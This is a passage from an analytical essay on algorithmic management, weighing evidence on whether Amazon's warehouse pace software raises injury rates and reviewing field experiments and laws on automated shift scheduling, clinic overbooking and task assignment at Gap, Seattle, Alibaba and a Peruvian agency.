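Much of what the public knows about those studies comes from the majority staff of the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP), then chaired by Bernie Sanders, a long-standing critic of Amazon. The staff's report, *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), draws on public injury data, 135 interviews with workers, more than 1,400 documents, photographs and videos from workers, and 285 documents from Amazon. The workers volunteered, so their accounts are better evidence of what can happen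 in a warehouse than of how often it happens. Amazon supplied only eight internal documents on its studies of pace and injuries, and only after the staff had learned of them from testimony in a legal case in Washington state.

### How the software sets and measures the pace

In a warehouse with robots, stowers fill tall containers with goods, and a robot carries each container to a workstation. There, a picker takes out the item that a customer ordered and puts it in a bin for packers to box. The next container rolls up, often straight away, so the picker has little control over when the next task arrives.

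The software also measures a worker's "rate", the number of items handled per hour, and "takt time", the number of seconds between one scan and the next. It records "unknown idle time" when a worker is inactive or logged off without an approved reason. Workers told the Senate HELP Committee's staff that managers expected up to 350 items an hour for stowing, 450 for picking and 600 for sealing small packages. At 600 an hour, a packer repeats the same movements every six seconds, or 5,400 times in a ten-hour shift with an hour of breaks. One worker had to average 13 seconds or less between scans, including trips to the toilet.

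Managers decide how to act on the measurements. The software flags the slowest 5% of workers in a job for possible discipline, and in 2020 it flagged them only if they worked at half the expected rate or less. Repeated warnings can end in dismissal, though Amazon told the committee that this is rare. One worker with 48 minutes of unknown idle time said he had needed the toilet several times. His manager excused 14 minutes for the walk and gave him a written warning for the other 34.

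Amazon denies that it has fixed quotas. In its reply to the Senate report, Amazon says it bases its expectations on what each site's team is achieving that week, adjusted for the season. Such a standard rises when workers speed up. Suppose a site's workers average 300 items an hour, the company makes that the expected rate, and anyone at 150 or below risks a warning. If everyone works 10% faster, the expected rate rises to 330 and the warning threshold to 165, so nobody is any safer from discipline.

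Many workstations also offer games in which workers advance by working faster. Amazon says the games are voluntary and not intended to speed anyone up. But according to a program that junior managers use to check on workers, the games have raised productivity by 20%.

Items per hour is a proxy that leaves out the work's effect on workers' backs. No federal standard limits repetitive movements, so this omitted value can fall far before it reaches the floor in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. But a company can include back strain in what it optimizes. Amazon says its algorithms now direct workers to pick and stow between mid-thigh and shoulder height where possible, and that this reduced the cumulative force on the lower back by an average of 5%.

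### Amazon's injury rate

American employers must record any work injury that needs more than first aid. In 2023 Amazon's warehouses recorded 6.54 injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers, compared with 4.8 for the whole warehousing industry. Amazon's rate was 36% higher by these figures, and the committee's staff reported the gap as over 30%.

Amazon prefers to compare itself with warehouses that have at least 1,000 employees, because the buildings it includes in the comparison have 1,400 on average. The committee's staff object that only 40% of its warehouses are that large. They give these rates per 100 full-time workers:

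| Year | Amazon's warehouses | All American warehouses with 1,000 or more employees |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9.01 | 5.8 |
| 2020 | 6.59 | 5.5 |
| 2021 | 7.64 | 6.7 |
| 2022 | 6.97 | 6.8 |
| 2023 | 6.54 | 5.4 |

The comparison is also flawed because Amazon employs nearly 80% of the people who work in warehouses of that size, so the average mostly reflects Amazon's own rate. Suppose its large warehouses had 6 injuries per 100 workers in 2023 and everyone else's had 3. The average would be 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 3 = 5.4, which matches the published figure. Amazon's rate would then be only 11% above average but twice its rivals' rate. When the committee's staff excluded Amazon from the industry figures, Amazon's rate was nearly double the rest of the industry's in every year from 2017 to 2023.

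Amazon's best argument is that its recordable injury rate fell by 28% between 2019 and 2023 while its deliveries became faster, which it says would be impossible if speed caused injuries. But 2019 was an unusually bad year, and measured from 2017 the rate fell by only about 10%. Amazon also says it sped up deliveries by storing goods closer to customers. If so, the trend is weak evidence about whether a faster pace causes injuries, because parcels can arrive sooner without workers picking them faster.

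In 2021 Amazon promised to halve its injury rate by 2025. It reports that the recordable rate at its American warehouses fell by 16% in 2025, to 39% below the 2019 rate, which works out to about 5.5 per 100 workers. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2026), warehousing and storage had 72,800 injuries and illnesses in 2025, down from 77,000. The Bureau puts the industry's total recordable rate at 4.5, so Amazon was still roughly 20% above an average that includes its own workers.

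### What employers record

Some of the differences between companies may come from how they treat and record injuries. Amazon's lost-time rate, which counts only injuries that keep someone off work for at least a day, fell by 75% between 2019 and 2023, far more than its recordable rate did. Injuries may have become less severe, or Amazon may have given more injured workers light duties instead of sending them home. The Nation (2024) reported 5.1 light-duty injuries per 100 workers at Amazon, compared with 1.6 at other warehouses, so light duty probably explains part of the fall.

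This makes the total for both kinds of injury a fairer comparison than lost time alone. *Failure to Deliver* (2025), an analysis by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, reports 5.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at Amazon in 2024 and 3.0 at other warehouses. By its count, Amazon employed 39% of warehouse workers and had 56% of the serious injuries.

The remaining gap may understate or overstate the true difference. The committee's staff suspect that Amazon's on-site first-aid centres delay referrals to doctors, which would keep some injuries out of the records. Amazon denies this and says a federal investigation of its record-keeping found only small clerical errors. Other warehouses may also fail to record injuries, which would make the gap look larger than it is. But to account for the whole gap, they would have to leave nearly half of their serious injuries unrecorded.

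### Project Soteria

In the spring of 2020, injuries at Amazon's warehouses were 40% lower than a year earlier. Amazon had changed several policies at the start of the pandemic. It stopped monitoring workers' rates in early March, paused warnings for slow work about two weeks later, and allowed unlimited unpaid time off until May. The company set up Project Soteria to learn why injuries had fallen and how to keep them down.

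The team analysed more than 4 million data points on about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks. It tested 42 variables, including customer demand, staffing, the weight workers lifted and the warnings they received. The strongest correlates of injury included the number of orders at a site, the items a worker handled per hour and the total weight lifted. In some warehouses, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first warning for slowness, which the team attributed to stress and fear of dismissal. It concluded that the pause in warnings had helped reduce injuries. It also estimated that every 15 extra hours of flexible time off made a full-time employee 15% less likely to report an injury.

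Soteria's team recommended that Amazon keep the warnings paused while it studied them further, and that it test more generous time off at a few sites. Senior managers rejected both ideas. According to the team's August 2020 report, the managers wanted proposals that would reduce injuries "without negatively impacting rate/productivity". The team then suggested flagging the slowest 3% of workers instead of 5%. Amazon used the 3% threshold when it resumed the warnings that October, but later went back to 5%. The company maintains it never used Soteria, so its use of the 3% threshold may be a coincidence.

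The same report then used optimization to find the highest rate that would keep the likelihood of injury below a set threshold. For pickers in robotics warehouses, the answer was 341 items an hour instead of 282, if Amazon also increased unpaid time off by more than 600%, filled every post and issued far more warnings. This kind of optimization doesn't favor reducing injuries further below the threshold. The extra warnings also seem to conflict with the team's finding that warnings double the risk. The committee's staff found no sign that Amazon adopted the plan.

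Soteria's data were extensive, but the pandemic changed many things at once, which makes the effect of any one policy difficult to isolate. Injuries that began before a warning could explain part of the doubled risk after it. A worker with a sore shoulder may slow down, get a warning for it, and only then report the injury. People in pain may also use up their time off before they report an injury, so a low balance could be a result of injury as well as a cause. While the speed warnings were paused, managers gave more warnings for behaviour, attendance and safety, so the fear of dismissal did not go away.

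The annual rates are consistent with Soteria's conclusion. Amazon recorded 6.59 injuries per 100 workers in 2020 and 7.64 in 2021, the first full year after the warnings resumed. But other pandemic measures also ended around that time.

A small pilot gives more direct evidence. Between April and June 2021, pickers at a warehouse in Washington state spent at least a quarter of each shift on a different job. Musculoskeletal disorders (injuries to muscles, joints, tendons and spinal discs) fell by half. The average picking rate dropped from 300 items an hour to 260 at first, but by the end of the pilot it was higher than at the start. One warehouse has few injuries in three months, so the true effect could be much smaller. Amazon says it has since introduced job rotation at some sites, but it gave the committee no evidence that this came from the pilot.

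### The second team's analysis

In 2022, Soteria's team proposed slowing the work in robotics warehouses by adding 10 to 15 seconds before each new container arrived. Amazon's head of workplace safety had already asked another internal team, Core AI, to audit the project. Core AI's economists, engineers and scientists found no statistically significant causal effect of pace on injuries. In their data, people who averaged 250 items an hour had just over half the injury rate of people who averaged 100. Core AI suggested that some workers were both slower and more prone to injury, a quality it called "frailty".

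Amazon treats this analysis as a refutation of Soteria. Core AI was right to worry about differences between workers, but its own comparison has the same problem. Core AI could not follow individuals over time, so it could not tell whether working slowly led to injuries or injuries made people work slowly. One worker told the committee's staff that he used to pick 212 items an hour but managed only 55 after injuring his shoulder.

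Suppose a warehouse has 80 healthy workers who each pick 250 items an hour and have a 5% risk of injury each year. Another 20 workers have sore backs, pick 100 items an hour, and have a 10% risk. The faster workers are half as likely to be hurt, even if slowing everyone down by a tenth would reduce each person's risk. Core AI's comparison therefore cannot show how injuries would change if Amazon slowed the containers.

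Core AI also had no data on the rates managers expected, and acknowledged that people with high targets might rush and get hurt more often per item. Soteria had proposed a trial of slower containers, which would have avoided both problems, but Core AI recommended against it and Amazon did not go ahead. Amazon instead tested more frequent safety meetings for new employees and concluded that they reduced musculoskeletal injuries.

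In a third internal analysis, also from 2022, Amazon's Business Intelligence team found a strong correlation between productivity and injuries at robotics warehouses that handle small items, but a weak correlation or none at several other types of site. An Amazon witness called the analysis unreliable because it did not account for factors such as workers' tenure.

Amazon's strongest support comes from a July 2024 ruling in Washington state, where the labour department had issued the company four citations for unsafe working conditions. After six weeks of testimony, some of it about Soteria, a judge threw out the citations and ruled that the department had not established that the pace of work was hazardous. Amazon says the ruling was upheld on appeal, and the committee's staff noted that the state planned to appeal further. The ruling carries more weight than either party's account because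 the judge heard experts from both sides, but the state's failure to prove its case does not show that the pace is safe.

### Project Elderwand

Project Elderwand, which began around 2021, studied the lower backs of pickers in robotics warehouses. Its team estimated that somewhere between 1,690 and 1,940 picks in a ten-hour shift would put more cumulative pressure on the spine than was advisable, and proposed a limit of 1,940. That is about 216 picks an hour over nine hours of actual work. Pickers averaged 2,398 picks a shift, and at some sites they could exceed 3,000.

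The team found that risk climbs gradually, by 0.7% to 0.9% for every 100 extra items in a shift, with no sudden jump at the limit. The committee's staff also report an estimate that the limit would reduce the risk of musculoskeletal disorders by 19.1%. That estimate seems to be based on the assumption that risk falls in proportion to the number of picks, because going from 2,398 picks to 1,940 is also a 19.1% cut. At 0.7% to 0.9% per 100 items, the same cut would reduce risk by only 3% to 4%. The two estimates may cover different kinds of injury, but the benefit of the limit is much less certain than the 19.1% figure suggests.

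Elderwand and Soteria also reached different conclusions about acceptable pace. Soteria's optimized rate of 341 items an hour is 58% higher than Elderwand's limit. Soteria aimed to keep injuries from rising above a chosen level, while Elderwand based its limit on physical strain. Amazon's ergonomists did not take part in Soteria.

To enforce the limit, Elderwand's team wanted to adapt a program that already suggested a 30-second stretch or breathing exercise every hour. The new version would stop assigning tasks to anyone who worked too fast until they had taken a break. The team proposed a small trial first, mainly to see whether the change disrupted operations, and warned that the sample would be "too small to statistically validate the impact on MSD reduction".

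Amazon decided against the limit. In its reply to the Senate report, Amazon says the trial tested whether forced breaks slowed the work and reduced musculoskeletal disorders, and found the intervention "ineffective". An Amazon witness in the Washington case gave a narrower reason, that the program sampled people's work in a way that could not enforce the limit. If pickers kept exceeding 1,940, the trial could not show whether staying below that limit protects their backs. The sample was also too small to measure injuries. Amazon had good reason to reject that program, but it could still have lowered the expected rate.

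Amazon says it chose other ergonomic improvements, including adjustable workstations and the algorithm that favours comfortable heights. These may well help, but if back strain grows in proportion to the number of picks, a cap of 1,940 would reduce it by 19% for the average picker, compared with the 5% that Amazon reports for the algorithm.

### Robots, busy weeks and worker surveys

Robots change both the physical work and its pace. Carrier Management (2020), describing an investigation by the news organisation Reveal, reported that Amazon expected workers to handle about 100 items an hour in traditional warehouses and up to 400 in robotic ones. Amazon replies that injury rates in 2022 were lower at its robotics sites than at its other sites. But the other sites include warehouses for larger goods, so heavier lifting could explain some of the difference.

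Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran, three business-school researchers, studied severe and minor injuries separately. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) explains that they counted broken bones and traumatic falls, for example, as severe. Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds* reports that, across more than 140 Amazon warehouses, robots were associated with 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more minor ones. It attributes the increase in minor injuries to higher productivity demands and repetitive tasks in busy periods.

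An overall injury rate can hide this pattern. If a warehouse had 20 severe injuries and 80 minor ones before the robots came, these percentages would give it 12 severe and about 142 minor ones afterwards. Its total would rise by about half even though severe injuries fell. The findings fit the idea that the robots removed some dangerous tasks while the pace of work created new strain, but comparing sites with and without robots cannot fully separate the two effects.

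Comparing peak weeks with ordinary ones also helps separate the effects of pace and layout, because a building's layout is much the same on Prime Day, Amazon's annual sale, as a month earlier. The Strategic Organizing Center found that injuries rose by as much as 59% in the peak periods of 2023. Layout cannot explain that increase, but warehouses also take on temporary staff and schedule longer hours in peak weeks, and both can raise the number of injuries even if everyone works at the usual speed.

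Surveys can include injuries that never reach the official records. Fortune (2023) reported on what was then the broadest academic survey of Amazon workers, by researchers at the University of Illinois Chicago. Of nearly 1,500 workers, 41% had been injured on the job at Amazon, and 69% had taken unpaid time off in the previous month because of pain or exhaustion. The 41% covers injuries of any severity over a worker's whole time at the company, so it is not comparable with an annual rate of 6.54 per 100. The survey also had no matching sample from other warehouses, so it is evidence that pain is common, but weaker evidence that Amazon's pace causes more of it than a rival's would.

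### Quota laws and enforcement

By December 2024, at least four states, including California and New York, had passed laws on warehouse quotas. The committee's staff describe them as disclosure laws, which require employers to tell workers about any quota and how they may be punished for missing it. A proposed federal law, the Warehouse Worker Protection Act, would ban quotas that prevent workers from following safety rules or using the toilet, and would require federal regulators to write a standard on ergonomic hazards. The Nation reported that it would also forbid employers from tracking the seconds between scans.

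These laws depend on what counts as a quota. California fined Amazon nearly $6 million in June 2024 over its quotas, and the company responded that it had no fixed ones. A target that depends on how fast colleagues work is harder to write down in advance than a fixed number, but it affects the worker in much the same way and may be worse. One worker described the "existential dread" of having a rate without knowing what it is.

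Disclosure laws address that opacity more directly than they address injuries, because a picker who knows the target is 350 items an hour still has to reach it. They could reduce injuries indirectly if employers drop targets they would be embarrassed to publish, or if workers and inspectors use the information to challenge targets. The fall in the national injury rate doesn't show whether this has happened. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare similar warehouses in states with and without these laws, before and after the laws took effect.

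Federal penalties give a company of Amazon's size little reason to change. The maximum for a serious violation was just over $16,000 in 2024, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had proposed less than $300,000 in total for more than 50 violations at Amazon over two years. *Workplace Inspections by OSHA Dropped Over a Six-Month Period of 2025* (2026), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, shows that inspections fell 20% from the same months of 2024. Because employers report their own injury figures, the fall in inspections is also a reason for some caution about the improved figures for 2025.

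Some of the pressure on Amazon has moved to the states. In October 2026 a coalition of labour and community groups asked New York's labour department to investigate safety at the company, according to the Teamsters' *COALITION DEMANDS NEW YORK DEPARTMENT OF LABOR INVESTIGATE AMAZON SAFETY VIOLATIONS* (2026). Open Society Foundations' *How Union Members Organized to Hold Amazon Accountable* describes how union members at one New York warehouse got the state to investigate. Opening an investigation does not establish that a warehouse is unsafe, and the defeat in Washington shows how hard it is to prove that a pace is hazardous.

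### Pace, workforce and management

The effects of pace and physical design can't be fully separated, because the strain on a worker's back depends on both the force of each movement and the number of movements. A company can reduce either one. The job-rotation pilot, Elderwand's calculations and the pattern of minor injuries in robotics warehouses all suggest, through different methods, that the number of movements matters, but none gives a reliable estimate of how many injuries a slower pace would prevent.

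Differences between workers are a weaker explanation for Amazon's record than Core AI's analysis implies. Frailty might explain why one Amazon picker gets hurt and another does not, but Amazon's workers would have to be much frailer than those at other warehouses to explain why its injury rate is nearly double theirs. A larger share of inexperienced workers could account for some of the gap, but public injury records do not include how long each worker had been on the job.

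The evidence is clearest that people, rather than software, made the important choices described in the internal documents. Senior managers resumed the warnings, turned down the cap on picks and declined to test slower containers after their own staff had told them that pace might be causing injuries. They may have doubted the evidence, as Amazon now says, but Soteria's team recorded productivity as the reason in 2020. The objective of the program that assigns tasks in Amazon's warehouses is not public, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the program trades workers' health for speed.

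The software still contributed to the harm, if the pace was harmful. A supervisor can time a few people for part of a shift, whereas Amazon's programs time hundreds of thousands of people all day and automatically pick out the slowest. The robots also set a rhythm that no supervisor needs to enforce. This automation makes a bad target more damaging than it would be if supervisors had to enforce it themselves, but it also makes the target easy to change. Amazon had to alter only one number when it went from flagging 5% of workers to 3% and back again.

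## Field experiments and comparison studies of automated scheduling

A few employers have let researchers change a scheduling rule and measure the results, though Amazon decided against a trial of slower containers. Several American cities have changed scheduling rules by law. Studies of these changes compare people who worked under different rules over the same period, so they give better evidence of cause than injury records or an inquiry into one disaster. Most of them concern shops and restaurants, where a program works out how many staff are needed each hour and who will work.

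### How shift software passes on uncertainty

*Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2018) describes how a retail chain typically makes a schedule. Head office takes a shop's sales or customer numbers from the same week of the previous year and adjusts them for business trends and weather. A formula converts this forecast into hours of work. Software then allocates the hours, first to full-time staff and then to part-timers, based on when they have said they can work. Part-timers usually offer more hours than the shop needs, so the software spreads the remaining hours thinly across many people.

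Demand forecasts are often wrong, and someone has to bear the cost. Suppose a shop needs four assistants on a quiet Saturday and six on a busy one, both equally likely, and a shift pays $75. Six fixed shifts cost $450. Four fixed shifts and two on-call shifts, which the shop cancels if the day is quiet, cost $375 on average. The $75 the shop saves is what the two on-call workers together lose in expected pay, and they still have to keep every Saturday free. An optimizer whose objective counts only wages will always select the on-call plan.

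A shop that publishes its schedule three days ahead instead of two weeks ahead has a better forecast of demand, but its staff have less time to arrange childcare or a second job. Some also work "clopenings", a closing shift followed by the next morning's opening shift. In a 2016 survey cited by Williams and colleagues, 80% of American hourly workers said their weekly hours varied, by an average of 38% of their usual hours, and 40% learned their schedule a week or less in advance.

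At the clothing chain Gap, changes in customer numbers explained only 30% of the variation in a shop's weekly payroll hours, although retailers generally say that changing demand makes unstable schedules unavoidable. Managers blamed much of the rest on head office, which changed promotions and deliveries after they had published the schedule. One manager expected 250 boxes and received 11. Another had four days' notice of an executive's visit and added at least 100 hours of work to prepare for it.

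The way hours were divided among staff added to the instability. In one Gap shop, the average hours of 21 part-timers stayed fairly steady from week to week, while each person's hours varied widely. Because the shop needed about the same amount of part-time work each week, customer demand and executives' decisions can't explain that variation.

### The Gap experiment

Williams and colleagues tested steadier schedules at 28 Gap stores around San Francisco and Chicago between November 2015 and August 2016. They randomly assigned 25 of the stores and kept three pilot stores in the treatment group, so 19 stores had the new practices and 9 did not. Gap had already told all its American stores to publish schedules two weeks ahead and stop using on-call shifts, so the experiment measured the effect of further changes.

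Managers in the 19 shops tried to use standard start and end times, give people the same shifts each week and offer some part-timers at least 20 hours. Staff could swap shifts through an app without asking a manager. Thirteen of the shops also received money for one or two extra assistants at fixed times.

Schedules became only slightly steadier. At the experiment's best point, an employee's shifts had a 66% chance of falling at the same time of day in treatment shops, compared with 62% in the others. Staff started or finished at least 15 minutes off the published schedule in 41% of shifts under the new practices and 46% without them. The average employee did not get more hours, although about half the part-timers wanted more.

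The effect on business was larger. The 2018 report estimated that median sales rose by 7% and sales per hour of work by 5%. Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers’ productivity* reports that a later journal article put the rise in sales at 3.3%. The shops also used 1.8% less labour, so productivity rose by 5.1%. The article attributes the labour savings to greater effort and less lateness. The Aspen Institute reports that workers' sleep quality also improved by an average of 6% to 8%.

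Gap's scheduling software did not change during the experiment, and managers in the treatment shops overrode part or all of its schedules more often than not. The program ignored differences in skill and made it hard to copy a schedule from one week to the next. When managers complained, some people at head office attributed the complaints to "emotional scheduling", a phrase that software vendors used.

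The experiment shows that the software's schedules were worse than available alternatives even by the company's own measure, sales, though it doesn't show what would happen if Gap removed the software. The program fitted people into a budget of hours without counting the sales Gap lost when an assistant arrived late or didn't know where the stock was. The error could also sustain itself, because head office based each year's hours on the previous year's sales. If poor staffing reduced sales one year, stores would get fewer hours the next.

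The sample was small, and the managers had volunteered. Five changes happened together, so nobody can say which one mattered most. Extra staff probably explain only a little of the gain, since Gap spent about $31,200 on them across 13 shops, or $2,400 per shop.

### Sleep, distress and Seattle's law

The largest body of evidence on workers' health comes from the Shift Project, which surveys hourly employees of large American retail and restaurant chains. *Consequences of Routine Work Schedule Instability for Worker Health and Wellbeing*, by the project's founders, Schneider and Harknett (2019), criticizes "just-in-time" scheduling, which keeps labour costs down by matching staff closely to demand. The Russell Sage Foundation reports that 64% of surveyed workers who had had a shift cancelled showed psychological distress, compared with less than half of the others. Workers with cancelled shifts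 were also more likely to sleep poorly (82% against 72%) and to be unhappy (43% against 26%).

These differences do not show that cancelled shifts cause distress. A manager who cancels shifts may also be rude or keep the shop understaffed, and unstable schedules tend to come with low pay. *Unstable hours, unequal health*, a 2026 study of national survey data, links volatile hours to health and finds different patterns for men and women, but it is also observational.

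A Seattle law that took effect in 2017 allowed a better test. It required large retail and food chains to give two weeks' notice of schedules and to pay extra for late changes and for shifts less than ten hours apart. *Improving health and economic security by reducing work schedule uncertainty* (Harknett, Schneider and Irwin, 2021) surveyed 754 covered workers in Seattle before the law, 747 in its first year and 441 in its second, and compared them with several thousand workers at the same companies in 24 other metropolitan areas.

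The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change elsewhere from the change in Seattle. The share of workers who had a late schedule change without extra pay fell by 19 percentage points in Seattle and by 6 elsewhere, so the estimated effect is a drop of 13 points. The estimate is fair only if Seattle would otherwise have followed the same trend as the other cities. Harknett and colleagues had no earlier data on Seattle to check this, but schedules in places without such laws barely changed between 2017 and 2019.

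After two years, the law had raised the share of workers with two weeks' notice by 11 percentage points, the share who slept well by 11, and the share who were happy by 7. It had cut the share in material hardship, such as going hungry or struggling with bills, by 10 points. It had no significant effect on psychological distress. The law hardly reduced cancelled shifts, the practice behind the 64% figure, so this result contradicts the earlier surveys less than it seems to.

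The gain in sleep is surprisingly large for such a modest change in schedules. The average worker reported nearly three of the six kinds of unpredictability measured, and the law reduced that number by 0.5. Harknett and colleagues also estimate that removing all six kinds would raise the share of good sleepers from 31% to 80%, which requires extrapolating to a change six times as large as the one they observed. Their estimate also assumes that the law helped people only by making schedules predictable, but the law gave some workers extra pay, which could reduce hardship by itself.

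The effects were somewhat smaller when the comparison group was workers just outside the city. Shops there may have copied the scheduling practices of their Seattle branches, or the main estimate may be too high. After two years, more than 40% of covered workers in Seattle still had less than two weeks' notice of their schedules.

### Five laws compared

Schneider, Harknett and Arbelaez (2026), in *Fair Workweek laws in the US*, evaluated laws in Seattle, Oregon, New York City, Chicago and Philadelphia, using survey responses from 87,123 workers at 217 companies. On average, the laws raised the share of workers with two weeks' notice of their schedules by 13 points, from 45%. They reduced the share who worked a closing shift followed by an opening shift the next morning by 8 points, and the share whose shifts changed at the last minute by about 6 points. The laws had no detectable effect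 on cancelled shifts, on-call shifts or weekly hours, and employers did not cut wages or benefits to compensate.

The results for notice agree well with those of the earlier Seattle study, but the new study does not confirm the earlier findings on sleep and hardship because it did not estimate those effects. A weakness of both studies is that the Shift Project recruits through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and only about 1.1% of the people who see one complete the survey. However, Schneider and colleagues report that their samples closely match standard government surveys on wages and schedules.

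Evidence from other researchers is mixed. Schneider and colleagues cite an analysis of software records from three employers, which also found more advance notice and no fall in hiring. Another team interviewed 98 workers in Oregon and concluded that the state's law was broadly ineffective. A study based on a national survey found that such laws increased involuntary part-time work, but Schneider and colleagues object that this study could not properly identify which workers the laws covered.

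The laws also worked much better in some cities than in others. The gain in notice was 25 points in New York and about 5 in Philadelphia, although the laws are similar. New York has imposed the largest penalties, which suggests that enforcement explains part of the difference. But the cities differ in other ways too. New York's estimate covers only fast-food workers, and Chicago's law took effect early in the pandemic.

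For a scheduling program, two weeks' notice is a constraint, while extra pay for a late change is a cost that its designers can add to the objective. The notice rule is easier to apply because anybody can check when a schedule was published. Managers were often unsure when a change required extra pay, and some employers exploited the ambiguity. If employers can avoid the extra pay this way, it has little effect on the schedules the optimizer produces.

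### Overbooked appointments

Many medical clinics book two patients into some slots so that the doctor isn't left idle when someone misses an appointment. In *Overbooked and Overlooked*, Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2022) studied programs that use machine learning to predict who will miss an appointment and then choose the schedule that minimizes a weighted sum of patients' waiting time and the doctor's idle time and overtime.

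The logic needs only two patients. A clinic has a free 20-minute slot at 11:00. The last slot of the morning, at 11:40, already has a patient who always comes, but the clinic can double-book it. Patient A turns up 90% of the time and patient B 60%. Whoever shares the last slot has to wait 20 minutes and keeps the doctor 20 minutes late. If the patient in the free slot stays away, the doctor is idle for 20 minutes. Counting every minute equally, the two possible schedules cost:

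- B shares the last slot: 12 minutes of waiting + 12 of overtime + 2 of idle time = 26
- A shares the last slot: 18 minutes of waiting + 18 of overtime + 8 of idle time = 44

The program therefore gives B the shared slot. B waits 20 minutes at every visit, and A never waits. If Black patients have a higher predicted risk of missing appointments, as in the data that Samorani and colleagues used, the program will give Black patients most of the shared slots. This can happen even if the program has no data on race. INFORMS's *New Research Shows How to Overcome Racial Bias in Healthcare Systems* (2021), a press release from the journal's publisher, says Black patients' waits can be 30% longer than other patients'.

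The clinic's objective includes waiting, but only as a total, so the program's score doesn't depend on who waits. This differs slightly from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's incomplete objective, which leaves out the thing that the program sacrifices. Patients who come reliably despite belonging to a high-risk group have a particular reason to complain, because they wait longer due to other people's missed appointments. Long waits might also discourage patients from coming back, which would make the prediction more accurate over time.

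Samorani and colleagues propose adding the racial gap in waiting times to the objective. According to an earlier abstract of *Overbooked and Overlooked*, this can eliminate the gap with no significant increase in cost. In the two-patient clinic, however, if A and B take turns in the shared slot, they wait equally often at 11:40, but the average cost rises from 26 to 35. Larger clinics probably do better because they can swap patients with similar no-show risks. If A turned up 62% of the time instead of 90%, taking turns would add only 0.6 minutes. The revised program requires patients' race as an input, which the original did not.

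Samorani and colleagues tested the method on simulated and real data. Their results show convincingly how the objective produces the gap, but not how patients or staff would respond to the new schedule.

### Algorithms in place of managers

*The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (Bai, Dai and colleagues, 2022) describes a 15-day experiment in a warehouse of the Chinese company Alibaba, where workers collect products from a list. The 50 participants were randomly assigned to receive their lists from an algorithm or from a person (Olin Blog, 2021). Those with the algorithm thought the process was fairer, and they worked between 15.56% and 17.86% more efficiently, according to Delve's *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms*.

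In a passage quoted by UCLA Anderson Review, Bai and colleagues attribute the gain to a process "seemingly driven by an algorithm", and call this a matter of framing. The gain did not come from better assignments. Workers who suspect a manager of favouritism may reasonably prefer a program. But the experiment provides little evidence about whether a program assigns work well, and 15 days is too short to tell whether workers would still trust it after a run of bad lists.

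In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) tested an optimizer's case assignments in an experiment with Peru's environmental enforcement agency, which had a backlog of legal cases against companies. Managers had always decided which analyst got which case. In 2023 the agency built an optimizer to complete as many cases as possible before their deadlines, based on how long each case was likely to take and how much time each analyst had. It generated a hundred allocations and chose the one with the highest projected productivity, a procedure prone to the optimizer's curse.

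In the final sample, 56 analysts received the program's lists. For the other 39, the agency erased the lists and let managers divide up the same cases. Analysts with the program's lists completed 38% of their cases by the end of the year, and those with managers' lists completed 44%. After adjusting for differences between cases and analysts, Ferreira and Cermeño León put the program's effect at minus 5 percentage points. If the program had made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time. A simpler estimate, which doesn't adjust for case complexity or analysts' experience, is about minus 4 points and not significant even at the 10% level.

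The likely reason is that managers gave more of the complex cases to experienced analysts. The program based its time estimates on the case, not on who would handle it. It also made lists for 34 analysts the agency had not yet hired, so it could not have accounted for their skills. The shortfall was concentrated in complex cases, as this explanation predicts. Gap's managers also complained about software that ignored skill.

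Managers may have had an unfair advantage in the experiment, because they had fewer analysts to assign and could think harder about each one. The program also suggested a completion date for each stage of a case, and the agency showed these dates for a random selection of cases. Showing them raised timely completion by about 4 points, mainly where managers had assigned the work. Part of that gain may have come from delaying cases without dates, since analysts had a reason to do the dated ones first.

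### When staff override the plan

The results from Gap and Peru suggest that companies should let managers overrule a program, but overrides can also make things worse. At Alibaba's packing stations, a program chooses the box for each order and the sequence in which to pack the items. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (2021) found that packers departed from the program's instructions for 5.8% of packages, and that this slowed them down. Some used information the program lacked to find a better solution. Others took a larger box to avoid a complicated arrangement.

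The researchers then changed the program to anticipate these departures, and assigned orders at random to the old or the new version. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* reports that, for the packages it targeted, packers switched to a larger box 23.8% of the time with the new version and 29.5% with the old, and average packing time was 4.5% lower with the new version. The old program had chosen the best plan for workers who followed instructions exactly, but packing was faster with a plan that wasted a little space and that workers would carry out.

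Amazon seems to have taken a different approach to managers who bypass its staffing software. *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs*, a Shopifreaks newsletter item, quotes an Amazon planning document that calls enforcement "our highest-leverage mechanism". It also describes managers' complaints that the program recommended staffing cuts after brief slowdowns and pulled workers away from urgent areas. The managers may be wrong about the program, as some of Alibaba's packers were, and the newsletter gives no data for checking their complaints. Amazon could test them by letting managers at randomly chosen sites overrule the program and comparing the results with those at other sites.

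### What a trial can catch

The studies that measured the clearest benefits for workers did not test scheduling software directly:

| Setting | What changed | Did researchers test a different program? | Who took part | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | Managers' scheduling practices | No; managers overrode the existing one | 28 shops | Nine months |
| Seattle | Legal duties of employers | No | Workers in Seattle and 24 other areas | Two years after the law |
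| Alibaba, picking | Who seemed to assign the work | No | 50 workers | 15 days |
| Peru | Who assigned the cases | Yes, against managers | 95 analysts | Five months |

At Gap and in Seattle, workers slept better after their employers changed the scheduling rules, so at least some of the earlier harm was avoidable. But a manager who writes the schedule by hand can also give only three days' notice. To measure how much of the harm the software caused, researchers would have to compare it with a manager who had the same budget and forecast. Ferreira and Cermeño León made a similar comparison for legal cases.

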